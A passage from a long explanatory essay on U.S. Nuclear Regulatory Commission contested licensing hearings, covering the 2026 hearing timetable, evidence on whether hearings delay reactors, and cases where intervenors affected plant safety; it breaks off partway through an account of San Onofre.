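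This rule helps intervenors less than it might seem to, because on safety the applicant has to prove only "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, which leaves room for some risk. Opponents of a license renewal at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, where part of the steel containment had corroded, wanted the NRC to define this as 95 percent confidence. The Commission refused in 2009, saying that reasonable assurance depended on technical judgment and compliance with its regulations, not on a numerical confidence level. An applicant can therefore meet its burden while admitting that its estimate is uncertain, as long as the judges think the safety margin is large enough.

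### What a board can order

The board rules on each contention in its initial decision and gives its reasons. It leaves the undisputed parts of the application to the staff. If the applicant wins every contention, the staff can issue the license once they finish their own review. If the farmer wins, the board can refuse to authorize the license, attach a condition such as a higher flood barrier, or require more analysis.

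Outright refusals are rare. In 1984 a board denied an operating license to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality control of the contractors' work. The plant got its license after more inspections and hearings.

The NRC treats the hearing evidence and the board's findings as additions to the staff's environmental statement. An intervenor who brings an environmental contention can therefore show that the published statement was inadequate and still lose, because the hearing has supplied what was missing.

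Even when a challenger clearly wins, the license may stay in place. In 2015 a board agreed with the Oglala Sioux Tribe that the staff had not properly considered the tribe's cultural sites at a proposed uranium mine in South Dakota. But the staff had already issued the license, and the board let it stand while the staff did more work. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that once the NRC had found a serious gap in the environmental review, it could not keep the license in effect merely because the tribe had not shown irreparable harm. But the court sent the case back to the agency without canceling the license.

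### Review by the Commission

The losing side now has 20 days to ask the Commission for review, down from 25. The Commission can decline, but it generally takes a case when a factual finding looks clearly wrong, when the board has decided a new or important legal question, or when a procedural mistake has harmed a party. On technical facts, it usually defers to the judges who heard the evidence. A party that loses before the Commission can go to a federal appeals court.

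A board's decision takes effect immediately unless somebody obtains a stay, so the staff can issue the license while an appeal is pending. In its March proposal, the NRC interpreted the President's licensing deadlines as covering the board's decision but not the appeal. The farmer could therefore win an appeal after the applicant has poured the foundations. To obtain a stay, the farmer would have to show, among other things, a good chance of winning the appeal and irreparable harm without the stay.

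### How intervenors lost routine cross-examination

For decades these hearings looked more like trials. Intervenors could question the other side's witnesses under oath before the hearing, send written questions that had to be answered, and cross-examine each witness. The AEC once believed the Atomic Energy Act required these procedures in every case. The NRC came to think that simpler hearings satisfied the Act for everything except uranium enrichment plants.

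In June 1998 the Commission asked its General Counsel how it could use informal procedures wherever it still held trial-type hearings, according to Cyr's *Proposed Rule Revising 10 CFR Part 2*, which proposed the new system. Two months later the Commission issued a policy statement on how boards should manage cases more quickly. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) then made the simpler procedure, Subpart L, the normal one for reactor licensing. The trial-type procedure, Subpart G, remained for enrichment plants and for disputes that depended on an eyewitness's credibility or somebody's motives.

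Intervenors lost pretrial questioning of witnesses and got automatic exchange of documents instead. They also lost routine cross-examination, which mattered more because it lets a local group that can't afford three experts make a case by getting the applicant's engineer to admit that nobody tested a component under the right conditions.

The NRC's position is also reasonable, because disputes about flood levels rarely depend on whether a witness is lying, and a judge trained in hydrology may well ask better questions than a lawyer would. But the judges don't represent any party, so they may not know which weakness the intervenor's expert considers most serious, and they can decline to ask a question that a party suggests.

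### Why the First Circuit upheld the change

The Citizens Awareness Network, a New England antinuclear group, and other groups challenged the 2004 rule. They argued that section 189a entitles intervenors to a hearing "on the record," which would have to meet the formal hearing requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule in December 2004, in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*.

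The court did not decide whether section 189a requires a formal hearing, but found that the new procedures would be adequate even if one is required. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a neutral decision-maker and a chance to present evidence and rebuttal. It allows only the cross-examination that "may be required for a full and true disclosure of the facts." The NRC told the court that its own test, whether a board needs cross-examination for an adequate record, was equivalent. The court accepted this but warned that its ruling would not protect the agency if boards later applied the test more strictly.

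The judges noted that the act does not guarantee pretrial questioning or any other particular way of getting information from the other side, and that intervenors would still receive documents. They added that applicants have the burden of proof and therefore "every incentive" to produce enough information for a sound decision.

The point about incentives is only half convincing. An applicant that has to prove its case will produce the evidence that helps it, but it has much less reason to volunteer a calculation that came out badly. The duty to disclose all relevant documents covers that gap. In 2026 Pillsbury cited the same decision to argue for limiting disclosure to what each party needs for its own claims and defenses. The firm argued that applicants would still have to answer the judges' questions, but the judges can't ask about a calculation they don't know exists.

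The 2004 rule did not make hearings short. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes them as still formalistic, lengthy and costly, and often about issues with little bearing on safety. Orrick is a law firm writing about its clients' industry, but the NRC also reports that hearings ran long. Its schedule allowed about nine months from the event that triggered the evidentiary stage to the initial decision, but the stage took substantially longer on average.

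The new rule moves enrichment plants to Subpart L as well. The First Circuit's reasoning probably makes this easier to defend, because the court thought the simpler procedure could satisfy the law on formal hearings. If section 1501 of the permitting act signed on December 3 follows the House bill, Congress has provided for informal hearings and so settled, for future cases, the question the court avoided.

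### The 2026 timetable

The NRC published the new rule on November 3, 2026, in response to two sets of deadlines. Under the ADVANCE Act, any hearing on certain combined license applications must finish within two years of docketing, the NRC's formal acceptance of an application. Executive Order 14300 allows only 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a license renewal. The old hearing schedule would usually have overrun the order's deadlines by a wide margin.

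The rule sorts cases into three tracks, and each hearing notice has to give a target completion date:

- The Standard track is for the most complex cases, such as the farmer's, and has a target of 262 days after the notice.
- The Focused track, for most license renewals and most changes that a plant's owner requests, has a target of 217 days.
- The Expedited track has a target of 147 to 162 days. It includes small power increases, such as those that more precise measurement makes possible.

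Gayed gives the total length of each track and the deadlines for petitions, admission rulings and initial decisions. On the two longer tracks, these deadlines and the long-standing periods for answers and replies add up to the total, if the shorter period for admission rulings applies to Focused cases.

| Step | Standard | Focused |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | 60 days | 45 days |
| Answers from applicant and staff | 25 days | 25 days |
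| Petitioner's reply | 7 days | 7 days |
| Ruling on admission | 35 days | 30 days |
| Hearing and initial decision | 135 days | 110 days |
| Total | 262 days | 217 days |

The farmer would learn on about day 127 whether there would be a hearing. The remaining 135 days have to cover disclosure, testimony, rebuttal, questioning and the writing of the decision. The hydrologist might have a few weeks to study the applicant's calculations and write testimony about them, possibly while working another job.

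Some cases will run past the target date. Gayed expects most proceedings to take 11 to 13.5 months from start to finish, and Newsroom America reports that the NRC is aiming for about a year. The extra months presumably leave room for later contentions, appeals or both. *Up & Atom*, the nuclear blog of the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the trade-off as more work early on in return for a shorter, more predictable case.

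### Starting before the staff have finished

Under the old rules, a board could admit a contention within months of the notice and then wait years to hear it, because the evidentiary hearing generally started after the staff finished their review. The Levy County intervenors waited more than three years for their hearing, which took place a few months after the staff completed the environmental statement in April 2012.

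Hearings are now supposed to start as soon as a board admits a contention. Nuclear News' *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* (2026) reports that NRC staff expected this change to save a year or more, and a shorter hearing stage to save another four or five months.

When a hearing starts affects the applicant's wait more than how fast it runs. If a nine-month hearing follows an 18-month review, the applicant waits about 27 months. If the hearing starts on day 127 instead, it ends after about 13 months, while the staff are still working, and adds nothing to the wait. The NRC could have met the President's deadline for a new reactor without shortening the hearing stage if each case had only one round of contentions. But applicants often change their applications, and the staff's review brings out new facts, so the March proposal left time for two complete hearings,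 one after the other, within the deadline.

When a hearing starts early, intervenors have to argue their case without the staff's finished analysis. NRC engineers can demand new calculations from an applicant and spend months checking them, work that few local groups could pay for. Suppose the board accepts the applicant's flood model on day 262, and a staff specialist finds an error in it on day 400. The staff may require a correction, and the farmer then gets the result without winning the case. If the staff decide that the error doesn't matter, the farmer has to meet the test for late contentions and start again.

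An early hearing also has an advantage for the farmer, because the staff have not yet committed to a finished evaluation and the applicant can still change the design fairly cheaply. A good point about the flood estimate might have more effect on day 200 than after the staff have spent 18 months approving it.

An exception in the rule lets a hearing wait if the staff can't yet take a position on the contention. This could matter most in environmental cases, where the staff have to defend a document they may not have written yet. Much of the old delay will return if the staff use the exception often, but if they almost never use it, some boards will hear testimony from experts who are still making up their minds. No case had tested the exception by early December 2026, because the rule had only just taken effect.

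### What the NRC dropped after March

The NRC kept the main structure of the March proposal but dropped its separate rulings on standing and contentions and its demand that petitioners provide more evidence at the start. Some of the sharpest criticism of both came from the law firm Pillsbury, which has represented applicants for decades and supported the aim of faster hearings.

Pillsbury argued that separate rulings would save little work because the deadlines were so short that applicants would have to prepare their answers on the contentions anyway. If the Commission later reversed a ruling against standing, the board would also have to consider the contentions for the first time late in the case, perhaps after it had already held a hearing for somebody else.

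The March proposal would also have made applicants answer each proposed contention with evidence and sworn statements, and let petitioners add evidence in their replies. Pillsbury objected that boards reject most proposed contentions, so much of this work would be wasted. It also feared that petitioners would file weak contentions and use the applicant's answers to repair them. Dropping the requirement that petitioners assemble a full case in their first filing also helped volunteers, who would have struggled to meet it.

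Pillsbury suggested keeping a simplified version of the staff's hearing file, a list of the relevant documents in the online library, partly to help intervenors find them. The NRC abolished the file instead. The firm also opposed cutting the time for the first exchange of documents from 30 days to 20, arguing that applicants often need extensions even with 30.

Other commenters mainly wanted firm limits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* supported clear deadlines and asked the Commission to tell boards to apply the admission standards strictly to contentions filed late in a case. The final rule kept the deadlines but made several 10 to 20 days longer than in March, to make up for the evidence that boards would no longer receive at the start.

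## Do hearings delay reactors?

The case for the 2026 timetable was based on the belief that contested hearings delay reactors. Critics of the hearings say that one adds months or years to a project, that even the threat of one costs money, and that the NRC nearly always grants the license anyway.

Hearings often took years, as Newsroom America reports. But a hearing can last that long without delaying the license, and even a late license may not delay the supply of electricity.

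### What counts as delay

The length of a hearing is easy to measure. How much it delays the license is harder to measure, because that depends on when the NRC would have issued the license if nobody had asked for a hearing. A hearing that ends before the staff finish their review does not delay the license. The delay to the plant is even harder to estimate, because a company with a license may lack the money, customers or finished design it needs to build.

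Indian Point, a plant north of New York City, had one of the longest hearings in the NRC's history and lost no operating time to it. Its owner, Entergy, applied in 2007 to run the two reactors for another 20 years. New York State and environmental groups persuaded the licensing board to admit many contentions, and the board heard evidence in 2012 and 2015. The NRC issued the new licenses in 2018, after the original ones were due to expire. The reactors kept running in the meantime because an NRC rule keeps an old license in force if the owner applies for renewal at least five years before it runs out. By 2018, Entergy had agreed with the state to close them early.

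Hearings on changes to an operating reactor's license rarely delay those changes either. If the NRC finds that a change involves no significant hazards, the Atomic Energy Act lets it approve the change first and hold the hearing afterward.

For new reactors, the cost of a delay depends heavily on when the hearing takes place. Until 1989 a company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and later an operating license to run it, and opponents could ask for a hearing at both stages. A hearing at the second stage could leave a finished reactor idle. A company that had borrowed $6 billion at 8 percent would owe about $40 million in interest for each idle month. A month's delay before construction costs far less, because the company has not yet borrowed most of the money.

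The NRC created the combined license in 1989 largely to avoid late hearings on finished reactors. It settles most disputes before construction, and afterward opponents can ask for a hearing only on whether the finished plant meets criteria already in the license. Some developers of advanced reactors, including Kairos Power with Hermes, have gone back to the two-step process, so they face the risk of a late hearing, although their projects are mostly smaller than the plants of the 1980s.

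### The NRC's own figures

Gayed reports a forecast from the final rule that 15 proceedings a year are expected to draw hearing requests. Boards would grant a request in nine of them, or 60 percent. Four of those nine would end without a hearing, leaving five evidentiary hearings a year, a third of the original 15.

The NRC said in its March proposal that the 60 percent figure comes from 20 years of cases. The figure for evidentiary hearings is more of a guess because it depends on how many companies apply to build reactors, and the agency expected up to nine such applications a year. In the past, opponents requested a hearing on nearly every application for a large new reactor but seldom on changes to existing licenses.

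Under the old rules, licenses in those five cases a year could easily have come nine months late or more, because the evidentiary stage usually took more than nine months and generally followed the staff's review. But a hearing didn't always add that delay, since a board could hear an environmental dispute once the environmental review was complete, while other staff were still working on safety. In Levy County, the license came about three years after the board's ruling, so the hearing can't have caused the delay at the end.

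Under the old rules, opponents could also cause delay with less effort, by filing a new contention just before the license was due. The NRC put the average time between filing and ruling at about three and a half months, so even a contention that the board rejected could delay the license by about that long.

The costs of contested cases are fairly small. Gayed reports that applicants, petitioners and the NRC would together have spent $59.9 million a year on these cases under the old rules and will spend $46.5 million under the new ones. With 15 cases a year, the cost per case falls from about $4.0 million to $3.1 million. The NRC estimates a total saving of $67.4 million from 2026 to 2030, of which applicants get $33.1 million, or roughly $440,000 per case. An applicant's work on an average case falls from 3,925 hours to 3,025.

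These estimates are rough. In March the NRC said it had no data on what applicants or petitioners spend. It assumed that applicants put in about as many hours as NRC staff, because they do similar work, and that petitioners put in half as many. At the hourly rates it used, the average petitioner's work came to about $580,000 a case, which must include a good deal of unpaid volunteer time. The averages also include cases that end when the board denies the hearing request, so a case that goes through a full hearing costs more.

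A larger problem is that the NRC counted only the work of litigation. It left out interest on money already borrowed, the cost of keeping a construction crew waiting, and any extra analysis a company does beforehand to protect its application from challenge. Gayed, who was recommending shares in a nuclear power company, thought the savings were modest and argued that investors should care about the time instead. That seems right. If the critics' claim holds up, it will be because hearings delayed plants rather than because of legal fees.

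### Studies of the building boom

The claim that hearings delay reactors dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when American reactors became much slower and more expensive to build. Plants started in the mid-1960s typically took five or six years to build, but many of those started in the 1970s took more than ten.

In March 1979 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes policy for Congress, published *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*. It concluded that utilities lost less time to hearings than to construction problems, changes in the NRC's requirements, and their own decisions to slow down when demand for electricity was lower than expected or they ran short of money. The report came out just before the accident at Three Mile Island, so it does not cover the years that followed, when delays were worst.

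The critics had some statistical evidence. Irvin Bupp, Jean-Claude Derian and colleagues found in *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (1975) that reactors that took longer to license also tended to cost more, and they took this as a sign that public opposition was driving up costs. It may have been, but the same pattern would appear if some reactors had harder safety problems, which would take the staff longer to review and cost more to fix even if nobody objected.

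Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and critic of nuclear power, offered a different explanation in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He calculated that the cost of building a nuclear plant, after inflation, rose 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed most of the increase to new safety requirements. As more reactors began operating, more things went wrong, and regulators responded with new requirements for the plants still under construction. Builders then had to tear out pipes and cables they had already installed.

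This doesn't fully clear the intervenors, because they pressed for some of those requirements. If a dispute at one site leads the NRC to write a rule for all sites, costs rise even at plants that never had a hearing. A study that compares contested plants with uncontested ones would miss that effect. Whether the added cost is wasted depends on whether the requirement made reactors safer.

Later research has put more weight on how companies managed construction. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. Regulation contributed to some of this, since inspectors wanted more paperwork and builders had to redo work. But paperwork and rework during construction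 are very different from a licensing board's questions about a flood estimate.

In 1981 the Commission feared that finished reactors would sit idle during their hearings, and it warned that the wait could cost billions of dollars. Its policy statement explained that for more than a year and a half after the accident at Three Mile Island, the agency had concentrated on reactors that were already running and on working out what to change. Applications for new operating licenses had waited, and the hearings on them had started late. A reactor finished in those years might well have sat idle during its hearing, but the accident was a large part of the reason.

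### Seabrook

The Seabrook plant, on the New Hampshire coast, is a strong example for the claim that hearings can delay a reactor. Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two reactors there for less than $1 billion and built only one, for about $6.5 billion. The finished reactor then waited more than three and a half years for permission to run at full power.

The company got its construction permits in 1976. Opponents had argued that the plant's cooling system would harm marine life by drawing in seawater through tunnels and returning it warm. The Environmental Protection Agency reversed its position on the tunnels more than once, and the NRC stopped construction for several months in 1977 and again briefly in 1978. Legal challenges directly caused these stoppages, which delayed the project by perhaps half a year.

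Financing problems caused more delay. In 1979 New Hampshire prohibited utilities from charging customers for a plant before it produced electricity, so the company had to borrow nearly all the money it needed. It ran out of cash in 1984, halted work for a time and gave up on the second reactor. Meanwhile, the builders had to make the design changes that the NRC required after Three Mile Island.

Workers finished the first reactor at Seabrook in July 1986. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had begun to require evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant, which at Seabrook included six towns in Massachusetts. A few months after the Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to help plan for those towns, saying that nobody could evacuate the beaches safely in summer. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that a utility could write the plan itself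 if a state refused. Massachusetts then contested the utility's plan before a licensing board. The utility went bankrupt in January 1988, and the NRC issued the full-power license in March 1990, 44 months after construction ended.

The hearing surely accounts for some of those 44 months, and possibly for more than a year of them, because the board had to work through the state's objections in detail. Meanwhile, interest built up on billions of dollars of debt. But even without a hearing, the company would have needed an acceptable plan for six towns whose state government would not help, and the NRC would have had to change its rules. The hearing can't account for most of the increase in cost, because most of it happened before the reactor was finished.

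### Shoreham

Shoreham, on Long Island, is the usual example of a reactor that public opposition stopped. The Long Island Lighting Company announced it in the mid-1960s at an estimated cost of about $70 million and eventually spent more than $5 billion. The reactor never produced electricity for sale.

The hearing on Shoreham's construction permit ran from 1970 to early 1973, which was extraordinarily long for the time. A local group, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, contested nearly everything about the project. The company had also decided to enlarge the reactor by about half after it first applied, and the *Calvert Cliffs* decision added environmental issues in the middle of the case. The hearing still probably delayed the start of full construction by a year or more. Probably the best argument that hearings ruined Shoreham is that the plant might have been finished before Three Mile Island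 if full construction had begun in 1971.

During construction, engineers kept revising the design, partly because of new NRC requirements, and productivity on the site was poor. New York's utility regulators later found that the company had wasted about $1.4 billion through mismanagement and refused to let it recover that sum from customers. In 1983, with the plant nearly finished, the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator snapped during a test. Demand for electricity on Long Island also grew much more slowly than the company had forecast when it ordered the reactor.

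Suffolk County decided in February 1983 that no plan could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant. Long Island is narrow, and many people living east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to get away. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. Federal law leaves nuclear safety to the NRC, so neither the county nor the state could veto the reactor on safety grounds, but both could refuse to help plan an evacuation. In 1988 the licensing board dismissed the county and the state from the case for refusing to hand over information, and in April 1989 the NRC granted a full-power license.

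By then the NRC's decision no longer mattered, because earlier that year the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for rate increases that kept it solvent. The state then closed the plant. The opponents won despite losing before the NRC, because a company that depends on the state to set its electricity prices can't easily run a reactor that the governor wants to shut down. The hearing gave them time to win this way, and without it the NRC might have licensed Shoreham for full power in 1985 or 1986. But the state would still have set electricity prices, and the county would still have refused to plan for an evacuation.

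Seabrook and Shoreham are famous because they were extreme cases. The NRC licensed more than 40 other reactors for full power during the 1980s. Many of those were also years late and far over budget, even though no state or county had refused to plan for an evacuation, which suggests that delays usually had other causes.

### Licenses since 2008

Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC issued eight combined licenses for large reactors. It notes that four of them went through an evidentiary hearing, which allows a comparison with the other four. The times below run from application to license.

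| Project | Years to license | Evidentiary hearing on the combined license? |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 3.9 | No |
| Summer, South Carolina | 4.0 | No |
| Fermi, Michigan | 6.6 | Yes |
| Levy County, Florida | 8.2 | Yes |
| South Texas | 8.4 | Yes |
| Turkey Point, Florida | 8.8 | Yes |
| Lee, South Carolina | 9.0 | No |
| North Anna, Virginia | 9.5 | No |

The four projects with a hearing took about 8.0 years on average, and the four without took about 6.6. That gap means little with so few cases, especially since the two slowest projects had no evidentiary hearing. How long a project took seems to depend more on how much the company wanted the license. The owners of Vogtle and Summer intended to build immediately, while most of the others lost interest once natural gas became cheap. North Anna's owner switched to a different reactor design and later switched back, and the South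 Texas project lost its main investor in 2011.

The NRC also stopped issuing final licenses for about two years from 2012, after states and environmental groups sued and a court found fault with its general analysis of what happens to spent fuel if no permanent disposal site opens. The lawsuit probably delayed more reactor licenses in this period than any single hearing did. Changing the licensing boards' timetable would not have prevented the delay, because the lawsuit concerned a rule rather than a particular license.

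Vogtle is the best test of whether hearings delay plants because its owners finished it. Opponents got a hearing on the site's environmental effects in 2009, three years before the plant received its combined license. The two reactors were supposed to start in 2016 and 2017 but started in 2023 and 2024, and the entire seven-year delay came after the hearing was over. During those years, suppliers delivered faulty or late components, workers had to redo much of the electrical work, Westinghouse, the designer, went bankrupt, and the cost more than doubled.

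Reactors were also years late in Finland and France, which don't hold American-style contested hearings before a panel of technical judges. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 started regular production in 2023, about 14 years late, and France's Flamanville 3 first supplied power in December 2024, about 12 years late. These were all first attempts at new designs after a long gap in construction. Hearings may well matter more if the industry gets better at construction, and licensing might become the slowest step for a country building its tenth copy of a reactor.

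### The threat of a hearing

The prospect of a long hearing can also affect a project. In 1970 Consumers Power had nearly finished its Palisades plant in Michigan when environmental groups intervened to oppose its operating license. The company settled in 1971, promising to add cooling towers and cut the plant's radioactive discharges to almost nothing, and the groups withdrew their opposition. A count of hearing days would make the case look harmless, although the company had agreed to spend many millions of dollars to avoid a longer hearing. The case is also evidence against the claim that hearings never change the outcome, because the settlement reduced the hot water and radioactive waste going into Lake Michigan.

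Other effects of the threat are harder to see. Companies may commission studies that are useful only for a legal defense, and NRC staff may write longer evaluations than their colleagues need because they expect someone to challenge their work. Engineers in the industry often say this happens, and it is plausible. But careful staff would do some of the same work anyway, and nobody has measured how much the threat adds.

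Records of licensing cases also can't include the reactors that companies decided not to propose. After 1978, utilities stopped ordering reactors for nearly three decades, and fear of another Seabrook may have been one reason. But when the Energy Information Administration studied in 1983 why utilities had canceled so many reactors, it mostly found slower growth in demand and trouble raising money. When gas prices rose in the 2000s, companies quickly returned, applying for combined licenses for 28 reactors between 2007 and 2009 even though they knew opponents could contest every one. They abandoned most of the projects after gas became cheap again, while the hearing rules stayed much the same.

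That history concerns large utilities, for which a contested case is a minor expense. At the NRC's March estimate of $459 an hour, 3,925 hours of an applicant's work cost about $1.8 million, or about 0.02 percent of a $10 billion project. For a start-up with a $50 million microreactor, the same case would take about 3.6 percent of the budget, and a year's wait might use up the money it had raised. If hearings deter anyone from applying, it is most likely to be start-ups like this.

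## Do intervenors make reactors safer?

The delay and expense of hearings would be easier to accept if hearings made reactors safer. At least some of the judges who reviewed licensing decisions in the 1970s thought they did. Until 1991 the NRC had appeal boards, which ranked between the licensing boards and the Commission. In 1974, in a case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, an appeal board responded to the complaint that intervenors contributed nothing. Its members had read the records of many contested cases, and they wrote that many of the substantial safety and environmental issues "were raised in the first instance by an intervenor."

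Those judges were well placed to know, but they gave no count, and an intervenor can be the first to raise an issue without changing the reactor.

Intervenors largely determine which issues the judges examine in a contested case. According to the NRC's 2009 digest of its case law, a board need not do its own research and may rely on uncontradicted evidence from the applicant and staff. If the farmer doesn't question the flood estimate, the board will probably never examine it.

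### What an improvement would look like

An intervenor could make a reactor safer in several ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- By winning a contention. The board's decision would describe the flaw and what the applicant must do about it, so these improvements are the easiest to find.
- By obtaining a settlement or a license condition, as the groups at Palisades did in 1971. The terms are usually on file, but they don't reveal what the company would have done anyway.
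- By making the applicant and the NRC staff prepare more carefully. This leaves almost no evidence, because the mistake never gets into the application or the staff's evaluation.
- By exposing a problem that later becomes the subject of a general rule. The rule is public, but it may come years after the hearing, and several people can usually claim credit for it.

In each case, it also matters whether someone else had already found the problem, and whether the plant itself changed or only the documents about it.

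### Emergency core cooling

Intervenors made their best-known contribution in a hearing about a rule. If a large pipe breaks, a water-cooled reactor can lose the water around its fuel. Emergency systems then have to flood the core before the metal tubes that hold the fuel get hot enough to become brittle and break apart. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at a government test station in Idaho tested this on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches across. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

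The AEC adopted interim limits in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group of academics in the Boston area, published a critique of them the next month, and intervenors raised the issue in one license case after another. To avoid arguing about it at every plant, the AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972. About 60 groups took part as one coalition. The hearing took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

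The intervenors contributed mostly by cross-examining witnesses, and they also got the AEC to release internal documents. They had not discovered the problem themselves, and they had no laboratory. Under questioning, experts from the national laboratories and some of the AEC's own reviewers revealed doubts about the calculations behind the interim limits, which the agency had been defending in public.

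In December 1973 the AEC issued a stricter rule. It lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, limited how much of the tube wall could oxidize, and specified how companies had to do the calculations. Manufacturers responded partly by dividing the power among more, thinner fuel rods, which stay cooler. General Electric, for instance, went from a seven-by-seven grid to an eight-by-eight one. The rule changed the fuel in reactors across the country, including many that had never had a hearing.

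The intervenors deserve only part of the credit. The new temperature limit rested on experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the AEC would probably have replaced its interim limits eventually. Later tests also went better than the critics had feared. In tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, starting in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the required calculations predicted. In 1988 the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations, although it kept the 2,200-degree limit. But the intervenors were right that in 1972 nobody had enough evidence to show that the emergency systems would work.

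In the same years, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the operating license of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. It alleged ten errors before the D.C. Circuit, which considered each one and upheld the license in 1974. Someone counting only license cases would record a defeat for the group and miss its part in the cooling rule.

Intervenors also won a useful precedent in a 1973 case about the Vermont Yankee plant. The licensing board had accepted five of their contentions as valid but let the reactor keep running while the parties argued about them. The appeal board held that the ban on challenging NRC regulations in a license case applied to everyone, so the company and the staff could not argue that a plant was safe enough without meeting a regulation, just as intervenors could not argue that the regulation was too weak.

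A new rule improves safety only if plants comply with it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS’s Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, the NRC adopted fire protection rules in 1981 largely because of a petition the group had filed in 1977, but nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met them.

### Byron and Comanche Peak

In January 1984, a licensing board refused an operating license for the Byron nuclear plant, apparently the first such refusal for a commercial reactor. The Rockford League of Women Voters and two other local groups had challenged the quality of the construction. Much of the dispute concerned Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor. A former Hatfield inspector testified about how the company certified its inspectors.

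NRC inspectors had already found in 1982 that some contractors at the Byron plant could not show their own inspectors were properly qualified. Commonwealth Edison, which owned the plant, had agreed to reinspect a sample of the work. The NRC staff expected this to settle the matter and supported the license. But the results were not yet in evidence, and the licensing board refused to approve the plant based on them or to leave the question to the staff. Byron is a good example of the boards' independence, which the NRC gave as one of its reasons for keeping them in its March 2026 proposal.

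On May 7, the appeal board agreed that the existing evidence did not justify a license, but held that the licensing board should have heard about the reinspection before refusing one (NRC 1984). The licensing board held more hearings that summer and authorized the license in October. The reinspection had found many small departures from the specifications, but the company's engineers concluded that none of them made the plant unsafe.

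It is therefore hard to name any part of Byron that is safer because of the intervenors, but they made the company defend its reinspection under oath before the plant started up. This would have mattered a great deal if the reinspection had been done badly, and nobody could be sure it had been done well until the board examined it.

Intervenors led to more physical changes at Comanche Peak in Texas. Two engineers who had worked on the plant's pipe supports, Mark Walsh and Jack Doyle, testified for a local group, Citizens Association for Sound Energy, that some of the designs were faulty. In December 1983 the licensing board ruled that the company had not shown it could catch and correct design errors promptly. The company then reinspected much of the plant, reanalyzed the pipe supports and modified a great many of them.

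Here, too, the intervenors were not the only ones to find problems with the construction. An NRC team found more in 1984. The board also influenced the repair program before deciding the case, by telling the company in 1986 which parts of the early results worried it. The NRC's digest cites this as a way for a board to let an applicant adjust such a program while it is under way.

The case ended with a settlement in 1988. The company paid about $10 million to the group and to former workers who had complained about the plant, and it gave the group's president, Juanita Ellis, a seat on a committee that reviewed the plant's operation. Some other opponents of the plant thought the group had sold out. But as a committee member, Ellis could learn about problems from inside the plant and raise them without drafting a contention.

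### Fixing the problem before the ruling

An intervenor can lose a case and still change how a plant is run, as happened at Oyster Creek. When the plant's owner, AmerGen, applied in 2005 to run it for another 20 years, local groups objected that the company had no plan for regular ultrasonic measurements of the containment's rusted steel. The licensing board admitted that contention in February 2006. Within weeks, AmerGen promised to take the measurements, and the board dismissed the contention as moot.

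The groups then filed a new contention, that the measurements would not be frequent enough. The board admitted it, held a hearing and ruled for AmerGen in December 2007, and the Commission and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling. The intervenors had officially lost, but AmerGen had promised to measure the steel only after a board agreed to hear a complaint that no measurements were planned. The NRC staff were also examining the corrosion and might eventually have required the measurements, but the timing suggests that the complaint at least made them happen sooner.

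A recent case in Texas is harder to judge. Long Mott Energy applied in March 2025 to build four high-temperature gas-cooled reactors in Calhoun County. The design has no leak-tight containment building and relies mainly on coatings on tiny fuel particles to hold in radioactive material. A local environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, asked for a hearing that August. Its expert, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the fuel could exceed 1,800 degrees Celsius in an accident, while tests had shown it to be stable only up to 1,600.

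NRC rules require an applicant to provide a schedule for any safety research it still has to do. Long Mott Energy's application had no schedule for testing the fuel, but the company added one in September 2025, about six weeks after the petition to intervene. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026), this ended the dispute over whether a schedule existed. The company also submitted new information about floods and used-fuel storage, both of which had come up in the case. The NRC staff had at first supported admitting narrow parts of three contentions, but they changed their position on some points after seeing these additions.

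In January 2026 the board admitted only part of one contention, so the group got a hearing on whether the company could pay for the plant. The group's petition may have done more for safety by prompting the company to add the schedule for testing the fuel. That gain was modest, since the schedule commits the company to the tests but doesn't show that the fuel will pass, and the staff might have asked for the schedule anyway.

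In a 1981 memo to a commissioner, Cotter, the boards' chief judge, wrote that the staff and applicants took more care over reports that others would examine in public. He thought that having to write down their opinions and answer detailed questions also improved the judgment of the staff's experts. Cotter had no comparison group and was defending the institution he ran, but he had seen a lot of staff testimony.

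### San Onofre

In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the two working reactors at San Onofre, on the California coast. The tube was in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Southern California Edison had replaced all the steam generators in 2010 and 2011. Inspections after the leak found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes, some of which had been vibrating against each other. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi, had underestimated how fast the steam would flow past them.

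Both reactors stayed shut, and in March 2012 the NRC told Edison not to restart them without its permission. In October Edison proposed running one of them at 70 percent power for five months and then checking the tubes again. The NRC was treating this as a matter for its staff and the company, with no right to a hearing.

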